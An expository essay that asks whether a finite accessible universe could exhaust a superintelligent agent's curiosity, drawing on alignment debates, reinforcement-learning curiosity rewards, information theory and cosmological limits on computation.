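# Whether a finite physical universe could exhaust a superintelligent agent's curiosity

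## The question and the terms it uses

A superintelligent agent is a hypothetical AI system that far outperforms humans at almost every kind of thinking. Some writers who expect such systems to end up running the world argue that this outcome could still be worthwhile if the systems are curious, because they would go on discovering things. That would require there to be things left to discover. The accessible universe, the region from which an agent can ever collect energy or signals, may be finite even if space is infinite, and a superintelligence could have billions of years to explore it. The question is whether an agent that values discovery for its own sake would ever find nothing left to be curious about.

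The best-known version of the claim comes from Elon Musk. In July 2023, Fortune (2023) reported his theory that a "maximally curious" AI would probably be the safest kind, because a superintelligence would find a world with humanity in it more interesting than one without. In February 2026, he gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a broader version based on the mission of his AI company, xAI, which is to understand the universe. Musk reasoned that understanding the universe requires being curious and existing, so an AI that held to the mission would want more intelligence in the universe, of more kinds, for longer, and would want to see what becomes of humanity. He expects the future to be "very good" to the degree that xAI's model, Grok, adheres to the mission.

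Musk's reasoning runs together a claim about human safety and a claim about the value of the future. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, attacked the safety claim in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023): scientists are curious about fruit flies too, and the flies seldom benefit. But the claim about value doesn't need humans to survive. Another blogger, Zvi Mowshowitz, concluded in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that Musk will be okay with the outcome so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. (Musk did tell Patel that he is "very pro-human", so he might reject that reading.)

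The essay *Varieties of Doom* considers a successor species that wipes out humanity and colonizes the universe. If the species is close to humans in temperament, grew out of human culture and keeps actively learning, the essayist guesses that its future would still realize perhaps 70% of the value that a human future could have had. The essay nonetheless calls deliberately bringing about such a succession an atrocity. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) says that similar views are spreading and treats them as one way humanity might give up setting its own goals.

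Alexander returned to the subject with a list of conditions in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024). He starts from a quarrel between Musk and the Google cofounder Larry Page, who called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life, and sketches two futures. In one, robots and cyborgs fill the galaxy with art, science and political squabbles that humans could not follow but would recognize as such. In the other, a paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, turns the galaxy into paperclips. For Alexander, the two futures differ in whether the AIs are conscious, whether they are distinct individuals, and whether they have art, science, philosophy and curiosity. He considers whether humans might merge with AIs, but doubts it. Even if AIs met all these conditions, he would be most willing to accept successors that did not replace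 humanity by force.

Curiosity is one of several conditions on Alexander's list, and an AI could meet it but fail the others. He also notes that an AI with any goal will have some curiosity. Even the paperclip maximizer will study physics, because that helps it build better paperclip machines.

Instrumental curiosity is seeking information only because it helps with some other goal. Terminal curiosity is wanting to find things out for their own sake. Psychologists make a similar but slightly different distinction. In *Boredom and curiosity*, a review of research on the two states, Seiler and Dan (2024) call curiosity instrumental when the information can bring rewards soon, and non-instrumental when it has no direct link to a current reward. *Metacognition of curiosity* reserves the word "curiosity" for the non-instrumental kind. These definitions suit experiments on people and animals, but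 they would misclassify an agent that plans very far ahead. An agent that runs an experiment today only because the result might improve its paperclip factories in a million years is still instrumentally curious.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think terminal curiosity is unlikely to appear. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, they deny that capable minds would develop curiosity from many different starting points. The essay is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book against building superintelligence. They agree that investigating the unknown is useful for almost any goal, but they don't think it follows that a mind would delight in discovery. A mind can instead estimate the value of information, meaning how much a piece of knowledge would probably help, and investigate whenever the estimate is high enough.

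Curiosity can lead to discoveries whose value no one could have estimated in advance, as when someone pokes at an odd patch of dirt for no reason and finds buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a mind without the feeling of curiosity could also pursue such discoveries. It could review past cases, notice that investigating oddities is sometimes worthwhile, and set aside time for it. It would then have no more reason to add the feeling than a driver has to take a pill that makes opening car doors delightful. They suspect that even an AI that started with a curiosity drive might replace it with this more efficient calculation.

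This argument shows convincingly that a superintelligence need not be terminally curious, but it is weaker support for the claim that one probably won't be. A commenter on *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, an earlier essay with the same thesis, objected that although a finished superintelligence could plan its way into curious behavior, something has to get it to that level first, and curiosity drives are a very effective way to train a mind. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves allow that AI systems might end up valuing some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

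*Varieties of Doom* quotes a list by Yudkowsky of what a good future would contain, which includes "learning, discovering, freely choosing". He values discovery, but disagrees with the optimists about whether AIs would care about such things. This report considers an agent that has terminal curiosity and keeps it, whatever its origin. An agent with only instrumental curiosity would stop inquiring once further knowledge no longer improved its plans, and might then, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine, repeat the best thing it had found until the end of time. Its stopping would not show whether the universe had anything left to discover.

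### What there is to be curious about

Some curiosity is about nature, and nature offers both laws and particular facts. The two differ enormously in number. "There are not that many of them", Musk told Patel about the fundamental laws of physics, adding that once people understand the laws, everything else is engineering. At the other extreme, Alexander imagines an AI that wants to know the nature and position of every atom in the solar system. Both agents are curious about the same physical world, yet one has a short reading list and the other an astronomically long one. (The second agent also has a shortcut. Alexander points out that it might destroy the solar system, since it could be certain of knowing every fact about an empty one.)

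Mathematical truths differ from facts about the physical universe. Whether a particular thousand-digit number is prime does not depend on what the universe contains, and there is one such question for each of the infinitely many whole numbers. An inquirer still needs something physical, such as paper, neurons or chips, to work out the answers.

People are also curious about things that minds make, such as problems, games, works of art and theories. An inquirer can create more of these as well as study existing ones. This kind overlaps with the other two. People invented chess, but which positions are winning is a mathematical question, and a theory of gravity is a human product that describes something people didn't make. The distinction is still useful because an agent could finish with one kind and have plenty left in another, just as a physicist who knew every law of nature might never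 have heard a string quartet.

### Three ways of running out

Imagine a woman who reads in her town library every day, purely because she likes finding things out. One day she stops.

She may have stopped because she has read and remembered every book in the building and no new ones are coming, in which case longer opening hours would not help her. This is exhaustion of supply, meaning that nothing of the relevant kind remains unknown.

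Exhaustion of means occurs when unknown things remain but an agent lacks what it would need to reach them. A reader with miles of unread books would be in this position if the library were closing for good, her eyesight were failing, or the next book she wanted were too long to finish in her lifetime. For an agent in the accessible universe, the missing resource would be energy, memory or time.

Exhaustion of interest occurs when reachable unknown things remain but no longer satisfy an agent's curiosity. Suppose a reader with good eyesight and a free afternoon is in a library with full shelves, but the only books she hasn't read are old telephone directories. She could learn thousands of facts from them, but she goes home instead.

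Losing interest in one subject is not enough to count as exhaustion of interest. Alexander mentions scientists who built colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen, then went back to other experiments on rats once they had found out. Seiler and Dan describe boredom in people and animals as a signal that the current surroundings no longer supply satisfactory information, which pushes the individual to look elsewhere. The reader among the telephone directories gets this signal but has nowhere else to look.

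The three can also hold at once, each for a different subject. The same woman might have read all the library's poetry, lack the years to get through its history, and have no wish to open the directories. Anyone who claims that an agent has run out therefore has to specify what it has run out of, such as laws, particular facts, theorems or games.

A finite universe does not by itself settle whether an agent's curiosity would run out. A reader in a finite library could stop reading for three reasons. If the collection is small and her life is long, she runs out of books, which is exhaustion of supply. If the collection is huge and her life is short, she dies still curious, which is exhaustion of means. If enough of the books are directories, she may lose interest before either happens. The outcome depends on how the number of books compares with the number of hours she has, on what is in the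 books, and on what she likes.

A finite universe does not necessarily contain a fixed supply of things to learn. If new events keep occurring, or if the agent creates new things to study, it can go on finding new material long after it has learned everything that was there at the start. Mathematics also offers infinitely many unknown truths, such as those about prime numbers, although the agent will have time to discover only some of them and may not care about most. To conclude that the agent would have nothing left to be curious about, we need a further premise linking the universe's finiteness to the supply of things to learn, the agent's means of learning them, or its interest in them. Each of these links requires a different premise.

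### Bits and description length

Comparing the supply of unknown things with the means of reaching them requires a measure of both. The basic unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as whether a fair coin landed heads. Twenty such answers can identify one book in a library of about a million, because each answer halves the number of candidates and $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576.

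If one answer is more likely than the other, hearing it yields less than a bit on average. For a coin that lands heads with probability $p$, the average information per flip is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This equals 1 when $p$ is one half. It is about 0.47 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, and zero for a coin with two heads. A record of a million flips of the two-headed coin therefore contains no information.

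The formula applies to a source with known probabilities and cannot measure the information in a single object, such as a book, considered by itself. Description length, also known as Kolmogorov complexity, measures this. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) defines it as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the object and then halts.

A program that amounts to "print 0 a million times" produces a string of a million zeros. Writing the number one million takes about twenty bits and the print instruction adds a fixed amount, so the description length is tiny compared with the string. If a string instead records a million fair coin flips, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, almost certainly no program much shorter than the string will print it. The best available method is to write out the whole string after the word "print".

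Grünwald and Vitányi prove the "almost certainly" by counting. There are $2^n$ strings of length $n$, but fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs shorter than $n-k$ bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one in $2^k$ of these strings has a description more than $k$ bits shorter than the string. With $k = 20$, the chance that a record of a million coin flips has a description more than 20 bits shorter than the record is below one in a million.

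Changing the programming language changes a string's description length by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, so the choice matters little for long strings. A more serious limitation is that no program can compute the description length of every string. An agent that has searched a long record for a pattern and found none cannot, in general, prove that no pattern exists.

Description length also ignores running time. *Measuring complexity* (2019) points out that some very short programs take a long time to run. A few lines of code can print the digits of pi indefinitely, so the first trillion digits have a very small description length, but a person who has the code and has not run it does not know the trillionth digit. Something with a short description can therefore leave a great deal to discover, and discovering it uses resources.

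Neither measure tracks how interesting something is. A string of coin flips has about the greatest description length possible for its size, but hardly anybody wants to read one. Alexander uses this to argue against formal definitions of curiosity. He points out that humans may be more complex than moon rocks by information-theoretic standards, but random noise is more complex than humans, so an AI built to seek complexity might prefer the noise.

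## What curiosity is, and when it runs out by its own definition

Engineers who try to build curious machines have long faced Alexander's problem of the AI that prefers noise. Most of them work in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. Since about 1990, some have added a curiosity reward, which the agent earns by exploring or learning, whether or not this helps with a task. They had to define curiosity with a formula, so we can check whether the reward must eventually stop under each one.

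### Surprise, novelty and compression

The simplest formula for curiosity rewards surprise. The agent predicts its next observation and earns more reward the larger its error. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, recalls that his first curious systems worked this way, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor improves wherever its error is high. In a world without randomness, a good enough predictor eventually stops making errors, and the reward ends. But an agent watching a television tuned to static can never learn to predict the next frame, so it keeps collecting reward as long as it watches. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Even without noise, a weak predictor can get stuck on patterns too complicated for it to learn.

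Another formula rewards novelty. The agent counts its visits to each state, meaning each situation it can be in, and gets a smaller reward each time it returns. A common rule sets the reward for the $n$th visit at $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the agent has spread $t$ steps evenly among the world's $S$ states, its next reward is about $\sqrt{S/t}$, so in a finite world the reward must fade. But it never reaches zero, and the total for visiting one state $n$ times is about $2\sqrt{n}$, which grows without limit. An agent could therefore keep collecting rewards by revisiting the same few states forever. If the rule rewards only first visits, the rewards end once the agent has visited every state. Static is a problem here too, since almost every frame is a state the agent has never seen.

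In Schmidhuber's later proposal, compression progress, the agent stores its entire history of actions and observations and looks for shorter ways to encode it. Its reward for finding one is the number of bits saved. An agent that discovered Newton's law of gravity would get a large reward, because one short formula shortens the record of every falling apple. An agent gets no reward for sitting in a dark room, because its history is already about as short as it can be, or for watching static, because no encoding will shorten its history. Schmidhuber thinks music works the same way. A song is interesting while the listener is learning its pattern, but dull after ten plays in a row or if it is too strange for the listener to find a pattern.

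A fixed record can supply only a limited amount of this reward. If the record takes up $n$ bits and its shortest description takes $K$ bits, the total savings cannot exceed $n-K$ bits. Even a growing history may not provide more. If the whole world runs on a short program and the agent has found it, the program already accounts for everything the agent will ever observe. The agent then has nothing left to improve, though it generally could not prove this.

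The reward can be very large before it ends. Suppose an agent has stored a trillion decimal digits of pi without recognizing them. The digits look random under ordinary statistical analysis, so the agent uses about 3.3 bits to store each one. When it finds the short program that prints them, it saves about 3.3 trillion bits at once, and seeing further digits of pi brings no more reward.

### A ceiling on information gain

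Information gain is the definition with the cleanest mathematics. The agent starts with a list of worlds it might be in and gives each one a probability $w_i$. Its uncertainty is the entropy of these probabilities,

$$H(w)=\sum_i w_i\log_2\frac{1}{w_i},$$

which is the coin formula from the previous section extended to any number of possibilities. An observation changes the probabilities from $w$ to $w'$ by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence. The information gain is the size of the change:

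$$\sum_i w'_i\log_2\frac{w'_i}{w_i}.$$

The average of this quantity over the observations the agent thinks it might make equals the expected fall in entropy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines information gain directly as that fall.

The ceiling follows in one line. Let $H_0$ be the agent's initial entropy and $H_t$ its entropy after $t$ observations. When we add up the expected gains, the terms in the middle cancel:

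$$(H_0-\mathbb{E}H_1)+(\mathbb{E}H_1-\mathbb{E}H_2)+\dots+(\mathbb{E}H_{t-1}-\mathbb{E}H_t)=H_0-\mathbb{E}H_t\le H_0.$$

The last step holds because the entropy of a list of possibilities is never negative. So the agent's expected total information gain cannot exceed the entropy of its initial beliefs, no matter how long it lives or how well it chooses its experiments.

An agent that begins with 1,024 equally likely worlds has an initial entropy of $\log_2 1024$, or 10 bits. If each experiment rules out half the remaining worlds, the agent learns which world it is in after ten experiments. If it can only check the worlds one at a time, the first check yields about 0.011 bits on average, and it will typically need around 500 checks. Either way it gains 10 bits, and further observation would add nothing. A particular agent might gain slightly more if misleading evidence pushed its beliefs toward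 the wrong world and later evidence brought them back, because both changes would count as gains. But no agent can gain more than 10 bits on average.

The ceiling depends on the agent's initial uncertainty, and the size of the universe matters only because it affects that uncertainty. An agent that considers infinitely many possible worlds can have infinite initial entropy. This happens with a prior (a set of starting probabilities) popular in theoretical work, which gives each world a probability of about $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the world's description length. Leike notes that the total value of information over an infinite future may then fail to converge unless the agent discounts the future.

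Even such an agent has a limited amount to learn in the world it actually inhabits. Suppose it gave the true world a starting probability of $w$. Its overall forecast mixes the forecasts of all the worlds on its list, so it gives any sequence of observations at least $w$ times the probability that the true world gives it. The agent therefore needs at most $\log_2(1/w)$ more bits to encode everything it ever sees than someone who knew the true world from the start. For 1,024 equally likely worlds, this is 10 bits again. For the prior based on description length, it is about $K$ bits. If a thousand-bit program describes the world, the agent needs at most about a thousand extra bits, however many galaxies the world contains.

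### A coin that never runs out

This argument fails if the true world had a starting probability of zero, which happens when the possibilities form a continuum. Suppose the agent has a bent coin whose chance of landing heads could be any number between 0 and 1, all equally plausible. As the agent flips the coin, the range of plausible values shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of flips. Halving the range is worth one bit and takes four times as many flips, so each doubling of the flips adds about half a bit. The expected total is approximately

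$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n-0.6 \text{ bits}.$$

A thousand flips yield about 4.4 bits, a million about 9.4, and a billion about 14.3. The total grows without limit, but reaching 100 bits would take roughly $4\times10^{60}$ flips, so in practice an agent would exhaust its means long before it had learned much about its coin.

The agent might also lose interest. The $n$th flip yields about $0.72/n$ bits of information, so an agent that ignores any gain below a millionth of a bit would stop flipping after about 720,000 flips. Leike describes BayesExp, an algorithm by Tor Lattimore that alternates between exploring and collecting ordinary rewards. It explores only when the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, but the threshold shrinks toward zero over time, so a gain too small to pursue today may be worth pursuing later.

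### Agents that want only knowledge

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), the computer scientist Laurent Orseau introduced an ideal agent whose only goal is knowledge. The agent prefers whatever observations it considers least probable. This is a good way to learn in a world without randomness, because any observation the agent did not fully expect rules out some of the worlds it had considered possible. Orseau proved that the agent is asymptotically optimal, meaning roughly that in the long run it pursues its goal as well as it could have if it had known the true world. The proof covers deterministic worlds that a computer could simulate, as Leike and Hutter (2015) specify in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*.

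This agent fails when its environment contains randomness. In a MIRI interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), Orseau conceded that it might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) fixes the problem by having the agent maximize expected information gain instead.

A fair coin shows why the fix works. If every world on the agent's list gives heads a probability of one half, seeing heads multiplies the probability of every world by the same factor, so rescaling them to add up to 1 leaves them unchanged. The 2013 agent therefore counts the flip as zero, while the 2011 agent counts it as a full bit of surprise. An agent that isn't yet sure the coin is fair will still watch it for a while, learning less and less, as with the bent coin.

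Orseau and colleagues prove that the new agent learns to predict the consequences even of actions it never takes, and that it avoids inescapable traps. A trap can attract an agent that only wants to predict well, because an agent stuck where nothing changes will predict perfectly. An agent that wants to gain information has no reason to enter one.

What counts as noise depends on the agent's list of worlds. Suppose each world on the list is a set of probabilistic laws. Once the agent knows the laws, the exact position of a grain of dust is a chance outcome, and looking at it yields no information gain. If the list instead contains a separate world for each possible arrangement of the dust, every look yields some. Musk's short list of laws and Alexander's catalog of atoms differ in this way, so the ceiling on information gain is low for an agent using Musk's list and astronomically high for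 one using Alexander's catalog.

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, ran simplified versions of these agents in a maze of 10 by 10 tiles. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward with probability 3/4. In one setup, the agents knew the layout and were unsure only which tile held the dispenser. With 100 equally likely tiles, they could learn at most 6.6 bits. Once the information-seeking agent had found the dispenser, it had nothing more to learn and wandered at random. The surprise-seeking agents stayed beside the dispenser because its rewards were the only unpredictable thing left.

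In another version, the maze was the same, but the agents kept a separate estimate of what each tile was like, which changed what there was to learn. After 440 steps, the information-seeking agent had seen more than 90% of the maze and was still learning from tiles it had already visited, because it kept refining its estimates. Aslanides's thesis, *AIXIjs* (2017), adds a demonstration in which a tile of random symbols next to the starting point traps the surprise-seekers, while the information-seeker explores normally.

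### How curiosity fades in experiments

Tracking every possible world takes far too much computation for most practical systems, so engineers use substitutes for information gain that are easier to compute. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, reward learning progress. Their agent uses a model to predict its next observation, and the reward is the error expected from the model's previous version minus the error of the current one. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, this reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero.

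The first test of the reward used images of handwritten digits. One image of a zero was always followed by the same image, and an image of a one was followed by a random digit from two to nine. The reward for watching either sequence fell to zero within about 150 steps. A competing method, designed to estimate how much of its error is noise, took about 400 steps and for part of that time gave the random sequence a higher reward. A third method, which rewards observations that look unlike earlier ones, gave the random sequence a higher reward throughout.

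Hou and colleagues also simulated a car in a valley and added an action that replaced the agent's view with random numbers. Without this action, an agent rewarded for its prediction errors covered 91% of the possible states, and an agent rewarded for learning progress covered 77%. With the action available, coverage fell to 13% for the prediction-error agent and 67% for the learning-progress agent.

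In these experiments, an agent whose curiosity reward has faded to nothing may still have things to learn. When Hou and colleagues ran their agent on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an old Atari game with many rooms and few rewards, its curiosity reward declined as it got to know the area it could reach. After about 20 million steps it reached a new region, and the reward rose sharply again. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) points out that a reward based on falling error can also miss learning, because a model's error can stay flat for a while even though the model is still changing internally. The paper proposes measuring changes in the model's parameters instead.

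A well-known older remedy for fading rewards is to make the agent forget. In *Never Give Up* (2020), Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues gave their agent a short-term memory of visited states and emptied it at the start of every episode, or round of play. A state can then count as new even if the agent has been there many times, as the survey *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. The agent also had a long-term novelty signal, which adjusted the short-term reward according to how unfamiliar the state was over the agent's whole lifetime. Another survey, *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), describes a related method that rewards only the first visit to a state in each episode, so that the agent can't collect more reward by stepping back and forth between old states and new ones.

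Resetting the memory keeps the reward coming without adding anything to the world. Similarly, the agent with 1,024 possible worlds could erase what it had learned and earn its 10 bits again. The trick works for Badia and colleagues, who wanted their agent to keep exploring a game, but that does not show whether a superintelligence would want to live this way.

### Curiosity rewards for language models

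Since 2025, researchers have tried similar rewards on large language models. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained models on mathematics problems with answers that a program could check. They first tried a count-based bonus, which rewarded lines of reasoning that the model had rarely produced. It failed because their method of sorting the responses put most of them into the same or neighboring categories. An agent that sorted its experiences this coarsely would conclude that it had seen everything after exploring very little.

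Dai and colleagues then gave the model a bonus for answers, correct or not, to which it had assigned a low probability when writing them. They capped the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward so that the model would not favor novelty over correctness. In a second version, they trained several estimators to predict how well a response would turn out and gave a bonus where the predictions disagreed. Scores on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition, were about three points higher than with standard training. The researchers typically shrank the bonus on a schedule as training went on, so its decline does not indicate whether the model had run out of things to explore.

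Language models have a version of the noisy TV problem, because a few bizarre words can make a response extremely improbable. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) uses a similar reward and adds a penalty to keep a few very improbable tokens (words or parts of words) from dominating it.

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), including Schmidhuber, object to calling these bonuses curiosity. They argue that the bonuses track how varied a model's output is, whereas a curious agent should be improving its predictions of how the world responds to its actions. They consider AutoDiscovery a better example. This system records how strongly a language model believes a hypothesis before and after an experiment on real data, then rewards the change. This reward is close to information gain, and the ceiling would apply if the beliefs were those of a consistent Bayesian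 agent.

The objection seems right for present purposes, since a model could go on producing varied text forever without learning anything. Some evidence also suggests that current agents lack curiosity in a more ordinary sense. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested language-model agents in environments that contained ready-made solutions to their tasks. In one set of tasks, the agents found documentation for a command that would return the complete solution in more than 90% of attempts, but they used the command less than 7% of the time. They ignored something useful they had found, rather than running out of things to discover.

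### Curiosity about what follows from what

The ceiling on information gain assumes an agent whose reasoning takes no time or energy. To apply Bayes' rule perfectly, the agent must already know everything that each possible world implies, including all the mathematics. Probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so a proof cannot raise it. An ideal Bayesian agent would gain no information from computing the trillionth digit of pi, learning whether a thousand-digit number is prime, or reading a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

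So the ceiling does not settle whether an agent would run out of mathematics, which may well be inexhaustible. Compression progress comes closer to how real inquirers learn, because Schmidhuber defines it for an observer with limited computing power. Finding the program behind a long string of digits counts as a discovery, and he lists pure mathematicians among those this drive motivates. But an agent that already has a short program for pi makes no progress by computing the trillionth digit, unless the measure counts running time as well as length. If it does, a theorem that cuts a year of calculation to a minute also counts as progress. Schmidhuber's appendix includes such measures.

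Limits on computation also change what an agent can learn from its own creations. Orseau argued in the MIRI interview that a knowledge-seeking agent can't fake new knowledge by putting it into its environment, because it already knows what it would put there. That holds for an agent that sees every consequence of its actions at once, but an agent with limited computing power could write a ten-line program without knowing what it will print. Finding out might take more computing steps than the accessible universe can supply.

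## How much thinking a finite universe allows

The number of computing steps an agent can take depends on how much energy it can collect and how much each step uses. Physicists have estimated both, which gives about $10^{120}$ steps for the simplest kind of accelerating universe. Some also argue that a mind with a finite memory must eventually repeat itself, even if its energy never runs out. The energy limit depends heavily on how the universe will expand in the distant future, which astronomers currently disagree about.

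### Why the accessible universe is finite

Space may be infinite. In 1998, two teams of astronomers found that its expansion is speeding up. Physicists attribute this to dark energy, which makes up about 70% of the universe and remains unexplained. In the simplest account, dark energy is a cosmological constant, so every cubic metre of space always contains the same amount of it. Matter thins out as space expands, so dark energy eventually dominates, and space then grows at a constant percentage rate.

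In such a universe, a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. In *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (1999), the physicists Krauss and Starkman estimate that galaxies about 18 billion light-years away recede at the speed of light. If a signal is sent toward Earth from 20 billion light-years away, the light travels one light-year in the first year, but expansion adds about 1.1 light-years to the distance it has left. The signal gets farther from Earth every year and never arrives. From 17 billion light-years away, expansion adds only about 0.94 light-years in the first year, so the light gets closer and eventually arrives.

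Light that leaves a galaxy beyond the de Sitter horizon today will never reach Earth, and a signal that leaves Earth today will never reach that galaxy. If the expansion were slowing down, light that initially lost ground could still arrive, and there would be no permanent boundary of this kind. With a cosmological constant, an agent can only ever interact with a finite region, however much space lies outside it.

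The horizon also reduces what an agent can study over time. By Krauss and Starkman's figures, the wavelength of light from everything outside our local supercluster of galaxies will be about 5,000 times longer after 150 billion years, and will grow by the same factor every 150 billion years after that. After a little more than two trillion years, even the most energetic gamma rays would have wavelengths larger than the horizon. An agent that had put off studying distant galaxies could then no longer do so, although the galaxies would still exist.

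### The energy budget

In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman used the horizon to derive a limit on computing. They imagine an agent that sends self-replicating machines in all directions at nearly the speed of light. Each machine converts the matter it finds into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate at once, and beams the energy home. This works better than sending the matter back, because the expansion of the universe reduces a slow-moving object's kinetic energy faster than it reduces the energy of light.

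A machine can go only halfway to the horizon if its beam is to get home, since the trip out and the trip back each use up half of the distance that light can ever cover. A sphere of half the radius has one eighth of the volume. The beams also lose energy as space stretches them. If a machine is at a fraction $x$ of the distance to the horizon, the share of its energy that arrives is

$$\frac{1-2x}{1-x}.$$

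This is two thirds for a machine a quarter of the way out, one third at four tenths, and zero at halfway. Krauss and Starkman put the average at one eighth, which reduces the energy the agent collects to 1/64 of the energy in the matter within the horizon. That is about $3.5\times10^{67}$ joules, or what $3\times10^{23}$ stars like the Sun would emit in ten billion years.

Krauss and Starkman's average looks too low. Their calculation accounts for matter thinning out as space expands, but not for the growth of the regions that contain it. Averaging the formula above over the sphere gives about 0.36, which would nearly triple the total. They also note that today's matter still slows the expansion slightly, and that allowing for this would roughly double the harvest. Neither correction matters much for a number with 120 zeros.

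Computing requires energy when an operation is irreversible, meaning that it erases information. Resetting a bit to 0, for example, turns two possible states into one. Erasing a bit at temperature $T$ releases at least $k_BT\ln 2$ of energy as heat, where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. This minimum is lower for a colder computer.

But a horizon has a temperature. Like the edge of a black hole, it gives off faint radiation, and an observer inside measures a temperature of $\hbar H/2\pi k_B$, where $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $H$ is the expansion rate. This is about $3\times10^{-30}$ kelvin. An agent could keep its computer colder than that only by running a refrigerator, which would use more energy than it saved. Each erased bit therefore costs at least $2.6\times10^{-53}$ joules, and the total is

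$$\frac{3.5\times10^{67}}{2.6\times10^{-53}}\approx1.35\times10^{120}\text{ bits}.$$

To get this much, the agent would have to store its energy for something over a trillion years, until the microwave radiation left over from the Big Bang had cooled to the temperature of the horizon, and then start thinking. That radiation keeps the sky at 2.7 kelvin today. At that temperature, the same energy would allow only about $10^{90}$ erasures, fewer by a factor of $10^{30}$.

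Krauss and Starkman also consider letting the machines compute where they are and send home only their results. This avoids the losses in the beams, but each machine has only a limited time before the horizon cuts it off. They estimate that this arrangement would process about a sixth as many bits as a single computer at home, which has no such time limit.

Lloyd and Reilly (2025), in *Natural Intelligence*, estimate that all life on Earth has ever performed between $10^{50}$ and $10^{52}$ elementary chemical operations. These are not the same as erased bits, but if we count them one for one, the budget would cover the history of life at least $10^{68}$ times over. But an agent that doubled its computing power every 18 months would reach the limit in about 600 years, because a factor of $10^{120}$ is only about 399 doublings. Krauss and Starkman also give 600 years as the longest Moore's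 law could last.

### Why a newer estimate is larger

Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, estimates about $5\times10^{122}$ irreversible operations, some 370 times Krauss and Starkman's figure. Krauss and Starkman count the erasures an agent would have the energy to perform, while Gurses counts those the region inside the horizon has room for.

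Every erased bit adds at least $k_B\ln 2$ of entropy, or disorder, to its surroundings. The region inside the horizon can hold at most about $3\times10^{122}$ units of $k_B$. Gurses's figure is that limit divided by the entropy per erasure, so it doesn't depend on the energy available. At the temperature of the horizon, that many erasures would require about $10^{70}$ joules, which is the energy of everything inside the horizon, dark energy included. As far as anyone knows, an agent can't use dark energy as fuel if it is a cosmological constant. Matter makes up only about 30% of the total, and the agent can collect 1/64 of it. These two restrictions account for a factor of roughly 200 out of the 370. Most of the rest arises because Gurses uses the slower expansion rate of the far future, which makes the horizon larger and colder.

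So an agent would normally run out of energy long before it reached Gurses's limit, but the limit is still useful because it also applies to methods that use less energy. He points out that a black hole with nearly the maximum possible charge or spin is colder than the horizon, so an agent that dumped its waste heat into one might use less energy to erase each bit than Krauss and Starkman assume. Even then, it couldn't exceed $5\times10^{122}$, provided dark energy is constant and the laws that limit entropy hold.

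### The repetition argument

The other argument does not mention energy at all. It has four premises:

1. The mind has a finite memory. With $n$ bits, it can be in at most $2^n$ different states.
2. The mind is closed, so nothing outside it affects its state.
3. The mind is deterministic. Whenever it is in a given state, the same state follows.
4. It keeps running.

After at most $2^n$ steps, the mind must return to a state it has already been in, because there are no others left. By the third premise, it then does exactly what it did the last time, so it repeats the same loop forever. It can avoid this only by halting, which would violate the fourth premise. For example, a mind with three bits of memory has eight states and must start repeating itself by its eighth step.

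A closely related result in physics is Poincaré recurrence: an isolated system confined to a limited range of states will repeatedly return arbitrarily close to its starting state. Recurrence depends on that limit, and Ćirković's bibliography, *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, lists a 1979 proof by the physicist Frank Tipler that a closed universe obeying general relativity does not recur. A region inside a de Sitter horizon is more like a sealed box at a fixed temperature, where chance fluctuations could eventually assemble anything. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (Vaas, 2009) cites an estimate of $10^{10^{56}}$ years for a fluctuation large enough to start a new Big Bang. The original agent would be long gone by then, so it would gain little from this.

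A mind can avoid repeating a fixed loop if it isn't closed (it has a telescope, say) or isn't deterministic (it has a source of random numbers). But it still has only $2^n$ possible states, so it can have only a finite number of different thoughts, even if they come in a different order each time. To get past this limit, it has to keep adding memory, which takes matter or energy, and the supply of these is finite when there is a horizon.

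A mind that went round the loop would not notice, because its memories are part of its state. When it returned to an earlier state, it would have no record of having been there before and would be as curious as it was the first time.

### Testing the argument with numbers

The argument is valid, but it only guarantees repetition within $2^n$ steps, and $2^n$ grows very quickly. The available energy allows $1.35\times10^{120}$ erasures, or about $2^{399}$. If each step erases at least one bit, a memory of 400 bits, which holds about 50 characters of plain text, already has more states than the agent has the energy to visit.

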